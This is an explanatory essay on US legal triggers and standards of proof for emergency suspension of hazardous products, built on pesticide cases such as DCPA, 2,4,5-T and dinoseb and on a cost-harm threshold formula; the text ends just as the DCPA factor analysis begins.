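# Legal standards of proof for emergency suspension of dangerous products and activities

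## What an emergency suspension is and what must be proved

In August 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered everyone in the country to stop selling and using the weedkiller DCPA, because a study in rats showed that very low doses disturb fetal thyroid hormones. The order took effect at once, without a hearing, and EPA (2024) described it as the first of its kind in almost 40 years.

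An emergency suspension is an order that halts a product or activity at once, before the full proceeding that would decide whether it may continue. Legislatures have given regulators this power over pesticides, medicines, consumer goods, nuclear plants and much else, because evidence of danger often emerges after a product has reached the market and the ordinary way of removing it is slow. In the DCPA order, published in the Federal Register (2024), the US EPA assumed that a hearing on ending the product's registration would take at least 18 months. An emergency suspension can take effect in the meantime, but the regulator must then act on evidence that nobody has yet tested in a hearing. Whoever drafts the law therefore has to decide in advance on the *trigger*, which is the set of facts the regulator must establish before it may suspend, and the *standard of proof*, which is how convincing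 the evidence for those facts must be.

Regulators have other ways to protect people from dangerous products and activities. Refusing a licence keeps a product off the market, and the applicant loses nothing it already had. Cancelling a licence ends it permanently, normally after a hearing if the holder wants one. A fine punishes a past violation and may leave the product on sale, whereas a suspension need not involve any wrongdoing. EPA, for example, was worried about DCPA even when farmers followed the label. A recall brings back goods that customers already have. The DCPA order came close to a recall because it banned use as well as sale and let people ship the product only to return it to the company. EPA included these terms because growers still held stocks, although AMVAC, the only manufacturer, had told the agency in April 2024 that it had stopped selling its last DCPA weedkiller.

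### The five parts of a trigger

Statutes differ in how they describe the danger that justifies an emergency suspension. A common phrase is "imminent hazard", which roughly means a danger likely to do serious harm before the ordinary procedure can finish. Most of these standards involve the same five questions, which the first court to review an emergency pesticide suspension set out in *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan asked how serious the threatened harm was, how soon it would come, how probable it was, what benefits the public would lose, and what information the agency had when it decided. EPA cited the same five questions in 2024.

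Severity covers the kind of harm, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. EPA feared that the pesticide DCPA could cause low birth weight, impaired brain development and lower IQ in children. Some of this harm would be irreversible, and the children's doctors would be unlikely to trace it to a pesticide.

A probability of harm means little without a period attached. US pesticide law uses two periods. An ordinary suspension, which normally follows a short hearing, depends on the harm expected during the year or two that cancellation takes. An emergency suspension depends on the harm expected during the three or four months before that short hearing can finish. A danger that is close to certain over thirty years may be too slight over four months to justify an emergency order. The injury must occur within the period, but the symptoms can appear later. For example, a fetus exposed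 to DCPA this month might not show the effects until school age.

Lost benefits are counted over the same period, which usually makes them look small. When EPA suspended the herbicides in the Dow case, it considered three and a half months of use, noted that alternatives existed, and called the benefits nominal. But a few months can include a whole growing season. In *Love v. Thomas* (1988), Judge Alex Kozinski described farmers in the Pacific Northwest who had no substitute for the suspended weedkiller dinoseb and who estimated their possible crop losses at $39.2 million for that year.

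Some emergency suspension rules do not require the regulator to weigh the losses a suspension would cause or to determine how likely harm is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, may make an order immediately effective if public health, safety or interest requires it. The rule, headed *Orders* in the Code of Federal Regulations, does not separately require the Commission to weigh the loss of electricity. A wilful violation is also sufficient ground, without any finding about the probability of an accident.

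The severity, likelihood and timing of a product's harm, and the product's benefits, are facts about the product, separate from the quality of the regulator's evidence about them. People often confuse the facts with the evidence, especially when the harm itself is a matter of chance.

### Probability of harm and standard of proof

A hypothetical law lets a regulator close a cable car if there is at least a 5% chance that the cable will snap this season and kill passengers. The regulator must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the chance is at least 5%, meaning that this is more likely true than not.

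Suppose engineers put 400 lengths of the same cable through a season's wear in a laboratory, and 32 snap. The best estimate of the chance that a cable will snap is 8%, and with that many tests the engineers can be about 99% sure that the true figure is above 5%. The regulator may close the cable car, even though the cable would very probably have held. If the regulator instead has only an anonymous letter claiming that the cable is certain to snap, the alleged chance is 100%, but the regulator cannot act on the letter alone because there is little reason to believe it.

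The standard of proof applies to whether the chance of harm reaches the 5% trigger, not to whether the harm will occur. An operator who objects that an 8% chance falls far short of "more likely than not" would in effect raise the trigger from 5% to more than 50%. An official may make the opposite mistake and accept weak evidence of a 5% chance because a 5% chance is enough for a suspension.

A real case with this structure reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1980. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene, which causes leukaemia at high exposures, from 10 parts per million of workplace air to 1. The Court struck the new limit down. Three justices wrote that OSHA had to show it was at least more likely than not that long-term exposure at the old level posed a "significant" risk, though it needed nothing close to scientific certainty. As for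 what counts as significant, a chapter from the National Academies Press reads the decision as suggesting a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000. On that reading OSHA had to be more than 50% sure of a danger of 0.1%. (This was a permanent limit. An emergency measure might have needed less.)

The two numbers should be kept separate at a hearing, even though they can be combined into one. If a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a product carries a 10% risk of deaths, and a 50% chance that it carries none, the overall risk is 5%. That combined figure may be all the regulator needs to decide what to do. But the parties to a hearing can challenge and improve the evidence, and the tribunal needs a rule, which the combined figure doesn't provide, for who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

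### The ladder of standards

US law expresses standards of proof in words, which form a rough ladder.

| Standard | What the decision-maker must believe | Where US law uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Something may be wrong | Opening an inquiry or asking for data |
| Adequate evidence | There are reasonable grounds to think the fact true | Immediate orders to nuclear licensees; suspending a government contractor |
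| Preponderance of the evidence | The fact is more likely true than not | Most civil lawsuits; barring a contractor for a fixed period |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The fact is highly probable | Committing someone to a mental hospital; ending parental rights; taking away citizenship |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | Criminal convictions |

The law uses several standards of proof because a mistake can harm one side more than the other. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), which concerned a man whose mother had petitioned to have him committed, the U.S. Supreme Court described a standard of proof as dividing the risk of error between the two sides. Private parties in a dispute over money share that risk about equally. In a criminal trial, society takes almost all of it, accepting that some guilty people will go free. The Court chose the intermediate standard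 for commitment, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain for the state ever to prove future dangerousness beyond reasonable doubt. It also acknowledged that nobody had directly studied how jurors understand the different standards, and that the wording may make little difference in a particular case.

American courts apply the preponderance standard by default when a civil statute names no standard of proof. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to a dispute about overtime pay and said that a higher standard applies when a statute or the Constitution requires one, or in the rare case when the government takes unusually harsh action against an individual. Securities fraud and ordinary civil penalties are not among these exceptions. The exceptions all raise the standard, so a legislature that wants an emergency order to survive a later hearing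 on less than a preponderance would do well to write the lower standard into the statute.

That lower standard is usually adequate evidence, which is comparable to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. In federal contracting, it means information that supports a reasonable belief that a particular act or omission occurred. The nuclear rule mainly describes what falls short of the standard. Under that rule, a licensee can ask to have an order's immediate effect set aside on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

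A court that reviews an order afterwards applies a different test. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, judges ask whether the agency reasoned acceptably from its record, and they may uphold an order that they would not have issued. This matters in pesticide law because Congress set no standard of proof for EPA's own emergency decision, so the court's review sets the effective minimum, which is low. The Michigan court let the 1979 order stand on animal tests and a study of miscarriages that it called inconclusive but suggestive, and it accepted EPA's reliance on the miscarriage study "reluctantly".

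### Who has to prove it

Lawyers long used "burden of proof" for two different duties. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The burden of going forward is the duty to produce some evidence first, and a party that bears it and produces none loses the point without further argument.

In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether "burden of proof" in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies decide cases, means the duty to persuade or only the duty to produce evidence. The Department of Labor had been ruling for sick and injured workers when the evidence was evenly balanced. A judge had awarded benefits to one coal miner, Andrew Ondecko, after finding the evidence about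 his lungs equally strong on both sides. The Court ruled the practice unlawful because the party asking for an order must persuade, unless a statute provides otherwise.

The rules for nuclear plants and for pesticides assign the burdens of presenting evidence first and of persuasion to opposite sides. A nuclear licensee who contests an order's immediate effect must first present evidence that the order lacks an adequate basis, and the Commission's staff must then persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence exists. At a pesticide suspension hearing, under the Code of Federal Regulations, the side that wants the suspension presents its evidence first, and the side that wants to keep the product on the market has the burden of persuasion. The same division applies when EPA seeks to cancel a registration, according to *The Hearings* in the Code of Federal Regulations, but a company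 whose application EPA has refused carries both burdens. EPA explains that a manufacturer had to show that its pesticide met the legal test to register it, and that this duty lasts as long as the registration.

Where the standard is preponderance of the evidence, moving the burden of persuasion changes the result only if the evidence is balanced or missing. Evidence about a newly suspected hazard is often missing, and the manufacturer is often the one who could supply it. But the burden has little effect until someone starts a proceeding. AMVAC bore the burden throughout but did not deliver its thyroid study on DCPA until August 2022, more than six years after the deadline and four months after EPA had begun a separate action to suspend the registration for missing data.

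An agency also cannot always shift the burden of proof on its own. In the benzene case, OSHA's policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise. Four justices concluded that OSHA had exceeded its powers by relying on that presumption.

### Why an interim order needs less proof than a final one

Government contracting offers the clearest comparison. *How does suspension differ from debarment?*, the government-wide rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets an official suspend a contractor during an investigation if there is adequate evidence of a possible ground for debarment and immediate action is necessary to protect the federal interest. Debarring the contractor for a fixed period requires a preponderance of the evidence. Suspension therefore requires less proof of misconduct than debarment but, unlike debarment, also requires a finding of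 urgency.

The Michigan court compared emergency suspension, ordinary suspension and cancellation of a pesticide to a temporary restraining order, a preliminary injunction and a permanent injunction in ordinary litigation. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order to prevent irreparable harm for the short time until both sides can argue about a preliminary injunction. A preliminary injunction keeps things as they are until the trial, which may lead to a permanent injunction.

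Two arguments support the lower standard. The first is that a hearing is largely a means of gathering information, so a regulator who had to meet the final standard before holding one could almost never use the power. A federal appeals court made this point in 1972, in a passage that EPA quoted in the DCPA order, when it wrote that the function of suspension is "to make a preliminary assessment of evidence, and probabilities". The second argument is that a wrongful interim order can end within months, when the hearing exposes the error, while the injuries from a hazard left in use may be permanent.

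An emergency suspension requires less proof, but the danger must be greater. In the Federal Register, EPA interprets the court decisions on pesticides as requiring harm that is more likely, more immediate and more severe for a suspension than for a cancellation.

The argument based on the harm done by mistakes gets weaker the longer an emergency order lasts. An emergency pesticide order expires after 90 days unless EPA has issued a notice of intent to cancel, but that notice only starts the slower cancellation proceeding. If the manufacturer contests the cancellation and does not ask for the expedited hearing, the emergency order normally stays in force until the cancellation case is over. For DCPA, that meant an expected year and a half or more off the market on the basis of a preliminary finding.

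## How likely the harm must be: weighing the two kinds of error

The hypothetical cable-car law allowed a closure at a 5% chance of an accident, but that figure was arbitrary. A legislature can choose a better threshold by comparing the two errors a regulator may make: a false alarm, which suspends something safe, and a missed hazard, which leaves something dangerous in use. The chance of danger that justifies a suspension depends on how much harm each error would do.

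### The threshold probability

Suppose people living near a glass factory fall ill, and the regulator suspects fumes from the furnace. Finding out whether the fumes are to blame will take four months. Closing the factory for that time would cost $60 million in lost output. If the fumes are to blame, the closure would also prevent illness that the regulator values at $600 million.

Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *H* the harm that a suspension would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of suspending. Closing the factory costs *C* whatever the truth turns out to be. Leaving it open costs *H* if the fumes are harmful and nothing if they are not, which averages out at *p* × *H*. Closing is therefore cheaper on average when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or, dividing both sides by *H*, when

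*p* > *C*/*H*

The fraction *C*/*H* is the threshold probability. For the glass factory it is 60/600, or 10%. If the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the fumes are harmful, leaving the factory open has an expected cost of $120 million, twice the cost of closing it. At 5% the expected cost is $30 million, so the factory should stay open.

A regulator who closed ten such factories, each with exactly a 10% chance of causing harm, would expect to be wrong about nine of them. The ten closures would cost $600 million and prevent $600 million of illness, so a string of false alarms does not by itself prove that the threshold was too low.

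The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, frames the same comparison as one of gains and losses. An activity should stop when the probability that it is harmful, times the gain from stopping it if it is, exceeds the probability that it is harmless, times the loss from stopping it if it is. For the factory, the gain is the illness avoided minus the output lost, *H* − *C*, and the loss is the output, *C*. The condition is then *p*(*H* − *C*) > (1 − *p*)*C*, which simplifies to *pH* > *C*, as before.

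In Kaplow's version, a "more likely than not" rule fits only if the gain equals the loss, because only then is the threshold 50%. This happens when *H* is exactly twice *C*. Here, the harm from illness would have to be $120 million, but it is $600 million. An official who insisted on 50% would leave the factory open at a 40% probability of danger, accepting $240 million of expected harm to save $60 million.

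Many activities are also expensive to restart. Suppose restarting the furnace costs $20 million, on top of the $15 million of output lost each month, and harmful fumes would do $150 million of damage a month.

| Length of order | Cost of suspending | Harm avoided if the hazard is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $35 million | $150 million | 23% |
| 2 months | $50 million | $300 million | 17% |
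| 4 months | $80 million | $600 million | 13% |
| 12 months | $200 million | $1,800 million | 11% |

When the restart cost is fixed, a short order needs a higher probability of danger than a long one, because a short order provides less protection for the same $20 million. A brief closure "just to be safe" can therefore be harder to justify than it sounds, though this is no reason to prolong an order after the investigation has finished.

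Once the factory has closed, its owner will have to pay the restart cost no matter when it reopens, so another month of closure adds only $15 million and the threshold for continuing drops to 10%. At a probability of 12%, the regulator should not begin a four-month closure, but should not yet lift one already under way. Whether to continue an order is therefore a separate question from whether it was right to issue it, and the answers can differ even if the evidence has not changed.

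### How evidence changes the probability

Bayes' rule describes how new evidence changes *p*. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 25% is 1 to 3. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how often such evidence would appear if the hazard were real, divided by how often it would appear if there were no hazard.

If about 1 in 20 factories with similar complaints have proved harmful, the regulator starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. It then tests the neighbours' blood for arsenic. The average would be raised 60% of the time if the fumes were harmful, and 15% of the time, from other causes, if they were harmless. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, so a raised average changes the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. That is enough for a four-month order but not for a one-month order. A normal result would have lowered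 the probability to about 2%.

Kaplow stresses that the strength of a finding depends on the ratio between how often it would turn up in harmful cases and how often it would turn up in harmless ones. The 60% alone therefore doesn't show that the case is nearly proved. A finding that would turn up in only 1 in 100 harmful cases is still strong evidence if it would turn up in only 1 in 1,000 harmless ones.

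### Two cases in which severity made up for low probability

American appeals courts adopted part of this reasoning in the 1970s, without the algebra. From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and discharged about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth and other towns. The US government and several states argued that the waste contained fibres identical or nearly identical to a type of asbestos. Inhaling asbestos was known to cause cancer in workers, but nobody knew whether swallowing it was dangerous. After 139 days of trial, the district judge ordered the discharges to stop immediately, which meant closing a plant with about 3,000 workers.

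In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said it could not find that the fibres were more likely than not to cause harm. Dr Brown, an expert appointed by the trial court, would not put a probability on the harm, though he testified that the fibres should not be in the drinking water. The court still kept the injunction, because it concluded that the fibres gave rise to "a reasonable medical concern" and that this was enough to make the company clean up within a reasonable time.

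The risk of harm was not enough to justify closing the plant immediately. The opinion, which Justia publishes, calls the immediate closure an abuse of the trial judge's discretion. The company had offered to spend $243 million to move its waste to land and filter its air emissions, and the plant accounted for 12% of the country's iron ore, according to Resources' *Compromise on Taconite*.

Under the threshold formula, the same evidence could justify a gradual clean-up but not immediate closure. A gradual clean-up would end the exposure and keep the plant running. Immediate closure would cost far more and would avoid only the extra exposure during the changeover, so it had a larger *C*, a smaller *H* and a higher threshold. The court's own explanation, which contrasted "unpredictable health effects" with the "clearly predictable" consequences of closing the plant, is less convincing. Under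 the formula, an uncertain harm counts for less than a certain one of the same size, but it may still outweigh a smaller certain cost, and the court estimated neither the harm nor the cost.

The parties also disagreed, in effect, about a likelihood ratio. Researchers examined tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years and found virtually no fibres from the plant. Before the results came in, the plaintiffs' main medical witness had said that if no appreciable quantity turned up, there was no danger so far. Afterwards the plaintiffs argued that the samples were so tiny that the study could easily have missed the fibres. If so, a negative result was almost as likely with the hazard as without it, and was only weak evidence against the hazard. The court gave the study considerable weight as evidence that there was no emergency, but did not treat it as proof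 of safety.

The lake discharges continued for years. ELR's case summary *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976) records that the Eighth Circuit upheld a final deadline of July 7, 1977, more than three years after the trial judge's order, unless the parties settled their dispute over a disposal site on land.

The D.C. Circuit made the relation between probability and severity explicit in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). EPA had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline to an average of half a gram per gallon over five years. The Clean Air Act let the agency control a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least probable harm.

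Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for five of the nine judges, rejected both readings. He wrote that danger combines probability and severity, so a small chance of a grave harm may endanger the public as much as a large chance of a lesser one. The risk that justifies regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". This is the threshold formula with the cost held fixed, so doubling the harm halves the threshold.

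Wright did not include the cost in his formula, but he pointed out that EPA had chosen a gradual reduction over a ban. To ban an additive, the agency would have had to find that its replacement would not be equally dangerous. A regulator using the formula also needs to know how dangerous the substitute is, because any harm it does must be subtracted from *H*.

Wright also set a minimum for the evidence. EPA could rely on preliminary data and on suspected links that were not fully established, but not on "hunches or wild guesses". Judge Wilkey, dissenting with two colleagues, thought EPA had failed to justify its conclusions even on Wright's reading of the statute. EPA had claimed that many city adults carried too much lead, yet in a study of seven cities, at most three of the 1,935 people tested had elevated levels. The agency had not explained why it preferred other data.

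These precedents are less independent than they look. Wright first set out his view in January 1975, in dissent, when a smaller panel of his court struck down the lead rules. The Eighth Circuit drew on that dissent in March, and the next year Wright cited the Eighth Circuit in support. Neither court approved an immediate halt. A regulator defending an emergency suspension can cite both for the principle that severity may make up for low probability, but *Reserve Mining* is authority against stopping a large plant immediately solely because of a reasonable medical concern.

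### Kaplow's argument against a fixed percentage

In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) asked why the law should set the threshold of proof at 50%. He found the usual justifications brief and unsatisfying, and suspected that 50% appeals to lawyers mainly because no other figure between 0% and 100% stands out. When doctors decide whether to operate, they consider how likely the patient is to have the disease, as well as how much surgery would help a sick patient and harm a healthy one.

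His answer depends on what the legal decision is for. When a court punishes past conduct, the standard of proof matters mostly because it affects how people behave beforehand. A low standard deters more harmful acts but also discourages some harmless ones. When an official decides whether an activity may continue, the direct consequences of that decision matter most, and the threshold formula applies. The right threshold then "could be anything". He suggests that an examiner should be much surer that a driver is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary licence.

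High stakes alone do not justify a high standard of proof, because the threshold depends on how large the harm is relative to the losses a suspension would cause. If both were a hundred times larger, the threshold would stay the same. A manufacturer who argues that a suspension would be ruinous therefore also needs to show how that loss compares with the harm, and a regulator who argues that the hazard would be terrible needs to make the same comparison.

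Because the ratio of cost to harm varies so much, a single percentage for every product would be wrong for most of them. A statute can instead list what the official must weigh, as the five questions in the Dow case do. For a narrow class of products with similar costs and harms, it can set a fixed probability as the trigger, as the cable-car law does.

Kaplow assumes that agencies which license drugs and nuclear plants already weigh consequences in roughly this way, but he does not survey their practice. He gives two reasons to depart from the simple formula. First, the prospect of losing permission affects conduct in advance, so a drug company that expects regulators to act on weak evidence may invest less in research. Second, officials may abuse their powers against political opponents, which favours a higher threshold. He concedes that it is hard to tell in advance which cases need that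 protection, and that applying it to all of them would leave more real hazards in use.

### Objections to the formula

People often cannot agree on *p*. If Dr Brown could not give a figure after months of expert evidence, an official acting within days is unlikely to do better. But the official only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 13%, an official who puts *p* at 20% and one who puts it at 60% should both suspend. Officials cannot avoid the question by refusing to estimate *p*, since leaving the product in use makes sense only if *p* is below the threshold. If reasonable estimates run from 5% to 30%, they fall on both sides of the threshold and the formula gives no answer. The result then depends on who bears the burden of persuasion, or on a policy such as the EU's precautionary principle, which lets authorities act while the science is uncertain.

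Some evidence scholars object more broadly that judges do, and should, ask which side's account of the facts is more plausible, without using mathematical probability. This may work well for deciding what happened in the past, but it is a poor guide to suspension, because the danger may be too great to accept even if the more plausible account is that the product is safe.

Very large values of *H* cause a different problem. If someone alleges that the glass factory could do $1 trillion of harm, the threshold falls to 0.006%, and few people could honestly say that the probability is lower than that. Anyone with a frightening enough story could close anything. (The same worry arises over AI systems.)

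*H* includes only the harm that the order itself would avoid. If a four-month closure would avert 1% of an alleged $1 trillion catastrophe, *H* is $10 billion and the threshold is 0.6%. The costs of the order may also include a disaster, for instance if the suspended product is the only vaccine in an epidemic. An allegation that people would make just as readily about a safe factory has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it barely changes *p*.

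But that last point does not help if *p* was already above 0.6%. A legislature can deal with this by requiring some specific evidence of danger before an official may use the formula, much as Wright ruled out hunches. The requirement will sometimes block a suspension that the formula would justify. That seems acceptable if the evidence required is modest, because the requirement also prevents closures based on imagination. Where the evidence is real and the possible harm enormous, a very low threshold is correct, and Kaplow accepts that even a small probability of disaster may justify refusing to license a nuclear plant.

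The formula requires only a judgment of how bad the illness or death would be relative to the closure, so officials don't have to put a price on either. An official who judges the illness ten times as bad as the closure, for example, has a threshold of 10%. Sometimes the two harms are already in the same terms. In *Reserve Mining*, a union argued that long unemployment might damage families' health more certainly than the water would, and the judges found some merit in this argument.

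The ratio does not, however, account for who bears each loss. The factory's owner and workers would bear the losses from a false alarm, while a missed hazard would harm neighbours who may gain nothing from the glass. A legislature may give the neighbours' losses extra weight, which lowers the threshold, or compensate owners for mistaken closures. It may also tell officials to ignore the losses from suspension. The threshold is then zero and any danger would justify an order, so the statute must specify in some other way which dangers are too small to act on.

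## Pesticides: proving an imminent hazard

With few exceptions, nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States until EPA has registered it, or licensed it for particular uses. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires the applicant to show that the product will not generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". The Act's definition of the environment includes people, and an effect is unreasonable if the risk is too great given the product's economic, social and environmental costs and benefits.

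Section 6 of the Act applies the same balance to pesticides already on the market. EPA's DCPA order, printed in the Federal Register, summarises the section. The agency can remove a product in three ways, which differ in how far ahead it looks and whether the company gets a hearing before sales stop.

| Step | Period over which EPA weighs risks and benefits | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | The product's continued use in general | After a full hearing, if someone affected asks for one |
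| Suspension | The year or two that cancellation takes | After a short hearing, if the company asks for one within five days |
| Emergency suspension | The three or four months that the short hearing takes | At once, with any hearing afterwards |

EPA's *General Rules of Practice for Expedited Hearings*, in the eCFR, reserve the middle step for an imminent hazard that is not an emergency. Only a company that holds a registration can demand the short hearing, according to a Department of Justice brief, though other people whom the decision would harm can submit written arguments. The hearing must begin within five days of the request unless both sides agree to wait. After the evidence is presented, the judge has ten days to recommend a decision and EPA's Administrator has seven more to make it, so most of the three or four months is spent presenting evidence.

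FIFRA defines an imminent hazard as a situation in which continued use during the cancellation proceedings "would be likely to result in unreasonable adverse effects". An unreasonable threat to the survival of an endangered species also qualifies. Because the Act defines an unreasonable adverse effect as a kind of risk, EPA has to show that the risk probably outweighs the benefits during the proceedings. It does not have to show that someone will probably fall ill. This test is close to the comparison in the threshold formula.

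### A test from a case about refusing to suspend

Judges also ask whether there is a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm before the proceedings end. The phrase comes from Judge Leventhal's opinion in *Environmental Defense Fund Inc v Environmental Protection Agency* (1972), which EPA's critics brought because the agency had done too little.

In December 1970 the Environmental Defense Fund asked EPA to suspend aldrin and dieldrin, two insecticides that persist in the environment and accumulate in body fat. EPA began cancellation proceedings in March 1971 but refused to suspend the products in the meantime. It reasoned that farmers mostly put them into the ground, where they did not travel far, and that their use was declining.

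Leventhal accepted this assessment of the harm. Some scientists disputed it, but he thought the support of respectable scientists was enough for a preliminary decision. But he objected that EPA had dealt with the evidence on cancer in a single sentence and, after promising to weigh benefits against harm, had only mentioned what the insecticides were for. He also warned EPA not to limit "imminent hazard" to a crisis. It was enough, he wrote, if there was a "substantial likelihood that serious harm will be experienced during the year or two" that the proceedings would take. He sent the case back for EPA to reconsider, noting that it could suspend only some uses or cap the amount used.

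Leventhal therefore wrote the test to stop EPA from demanding too much proof before it acted. Congress rewrote FIFRA later in 1972, and courts applied his wording to the new version, where it now serves mainly as a minimum that EPA must meet. Crowell & Moring's *EPA’s First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024), a law firm's briefing for its clients, describes the standard as a heightened burden on the agency. Leventhal gave no percentage for "substantial". His phrase, read on its own, could suggest that EPA must show injury is likely, whereas the statutory standard concerns risk.

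EPA again declined to suspend aldrin and dieldrin in December 1972, according to the appeals court's later opinion in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. E.P.A*. The cancellation hearings did not start until August 1973. A year into them, EPA decided that new evidence showed an imminent hazard and moved to suspend. ELR's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1975) records that the D.C. Circuit upheld the suspension and confirmed that a substantial likelihood of serious harm to human health was sufficient. By then more than four years had passed since the group's request.

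According to ELR's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1976), the same court upheld the suspension of two more insecticides, heptachlor and chlordane, and confirmed that the burden of persuasion stays with the company once EPA has produced enough initial evidence of a hazard.

### The miscarriage study behind the 1979 order

EPA first used the emergency power on February 28, 1979, against many uses of the weedkillers 2,4,5-T and Silvex. Both products contained traces of TCDD, an unavoidable toxic by-product of manufacturing, and EPA believed that exposure was causing miscarriages. Dow Chemical, the main manufacturer, sued along with 20 other plaintiffs. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan had no existing definition of an emergency to apply, so it adopted Leventhal's test but shortened the period from a year or two to three or four months.

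EPA had two kinds of evidence. The first was that TCDD harmed the offspring of animals at extremely low doses. It affected monkeys at 0.002 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. In Dow's own rat study, more pups died in some generations at 0.001 micrograms, the lowest dose tested, so nobody had found a dose without effects. The plaintiffs conceded that TCDD was extremely toxic to the fetuses of certain animals.

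The human evidence came from Oregon. In 1978 nine women living near Alsea told EPA that they had miscarried because of forest spraying. The agency sent their questionnaire answers and other information to ten reviewers, mostly obstetricians and gynaecologists, who all concluded that the data did not demonstrate a causal link. EPA then turned to Colorado State University for a larger study, known as Alsea II.

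The researchers used six years of records from seven hospitals to calculate the ratio of miscarriages treated there to live births. They compared a forested area where 2,4,5-T was in common use with a control area in eastern Oregon and a nearby urban area where nobody sprayed it. The sprayed area had a significantly higher rate, with a marked peak in June. Its monthly rates also correlated with the amount of spraying two or three months earlier. The researchers added that correlation does not necessarily mean causation.

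The most serious objection from Dow's side was that the researchers counted only women who went to hospital. If 100 women miscarried for every 1,000 births in both areas, but doctors sent 60 of them to hospital in one area and 40 in the other, the first area's rate would look 50% higher with no chemical involved. The plaintiffs also said that many women in the control area had gone to Idaho hospitals, which the researchers had left out. Neither problem would readily explain the June peak, but the plaintiffs had other explanations for it, including summer visitors and a single abnormal month, June 1976.

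They also pointed to Seveso, Italy, where a 1976 accident had exposed the public to large amounts of TCDD. The first data showed no large rise in miscarriages, and an EPA expert conceded that there should have been one if Alsea II was right. The judge, James Harvey, gave this little weight because his information about the Italian studies was second-hand and incomplete. There was no human study of Silvex. EPA relied on the animal tests, on Silvex's chemical similarity to 2,4,5-T and on the likelihood that users of 2,4,5-T would switch to Silvex.

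Harvey let both orders stand, though he wrote that he would not have issued them himself on the same information. Under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, the plaintiffs had to show that the orders had almost no foundation, and he found most of their objections speculative. They had offered opinions, but no figures, on how often doctors in each area sent women to hospital. He excused EPA's lack of figures because a fuller study could not have been ready before spraying began in March. The plaintiffs had even less time, since Harvey ruled six weeks after the orders.

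The animal tests were the stronger part of EPA's case. But EPA acknowledged that it was Alsea II that had made emergency action necessary, so the case for urgency depended largely on the weaker evidence. A tribunal reviewing such an order might do better to leave it in force for a few weeks and require both sides to produce the missing figures, in this case the hospitalisation rates. The short hearing, which the plaintiffs had also requested, serves roughly this purpose.

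### Evidence of growers' losses

In October 1986 EPA issued an emergency order against dinoseb, a weedkiller that farmers had used for nearly forty years. Preliminary studies had suggested it could cause sterility in men and birth defects in the children of women exposed during pregnancy. Growers and food processors in the Pacific Northwest challenged the order. The trial judge accepted the health evidence but blocked the order for their crops. In *Love v. Thomas* (1988), the Ninth Circuit agreed that EPA had acted arbitrarily, because it had barely examined what these growers would lose.

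According to Judge Kozinski, EPA staff had about two weeks to assess nearly 100 registered uses while also working full time on other projects. They began with the largest crops and worked down the list. An EPA economist testified that they "flat ran out of resources" at green peas and snap beans, the sixth and seventh crops, and they never reached raspberries and other cane fruit. In their summary, the staff admitted that they had consulted no outside sources and that the effects on several crops were uncertain.

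EPA filled the gap by assuming that growers in the Northwest would fare much like growers elsewhere, although it knew of a reason to doubt this. Black nightshade, a weed that troubles the region's pea farmers, has a poisonous berry about the size of a pea, and processors reject crops that contain it. EPA had noted in its own documents that most alternatives to dinoseb controlled the weed poorly.

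The agency replied that the health risk was the same on every crop and that an emergency decision need only be preliminary. Kozinski might have accepted this if there had been no time to do more. But the main reason for the emergency had been the autumn treatment of potatoes, which was over by the time EPA published the order, and growers in the Northwest would not spray before March. EPA could have held the four-month suspension hearing during the winter. It could also have suspended dinoseb crop by crop or region by region.

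The decision requires at least a "rough and ready balancing" of health risks against economic losses. Kozinski limited the holding to the circumstances of the case, and wrote that EPA need not study every affected region before acting when human health is imminently threatened. He also accepted that the danger to farmworkers might have justified the order if EPA had considered the economic losses.

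This is compatible with the rule that the company must persuade EPA that a product's benefits justify its risks. EPA does not have to prove that the benefits are small, but it may not ignore evidence of large ones, and by October 1986 it already had substantial information about the Northwest. EPA also had more time in the 1986 emergency case than in the 1979 one. It had half a year to collect the evidence it lacked, whereas in 1979 the spraying season was days away and the plaintiffs produced little evidence about benefits over the next few months.

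### The DCPA order, factor by factor

DCPA, sold as Dacthal, stops weeds from emerging among crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. EPA organised the findings in its August 2024 emergency order on DCPA around the five factors from the Dow case, which it knew courts would look for.

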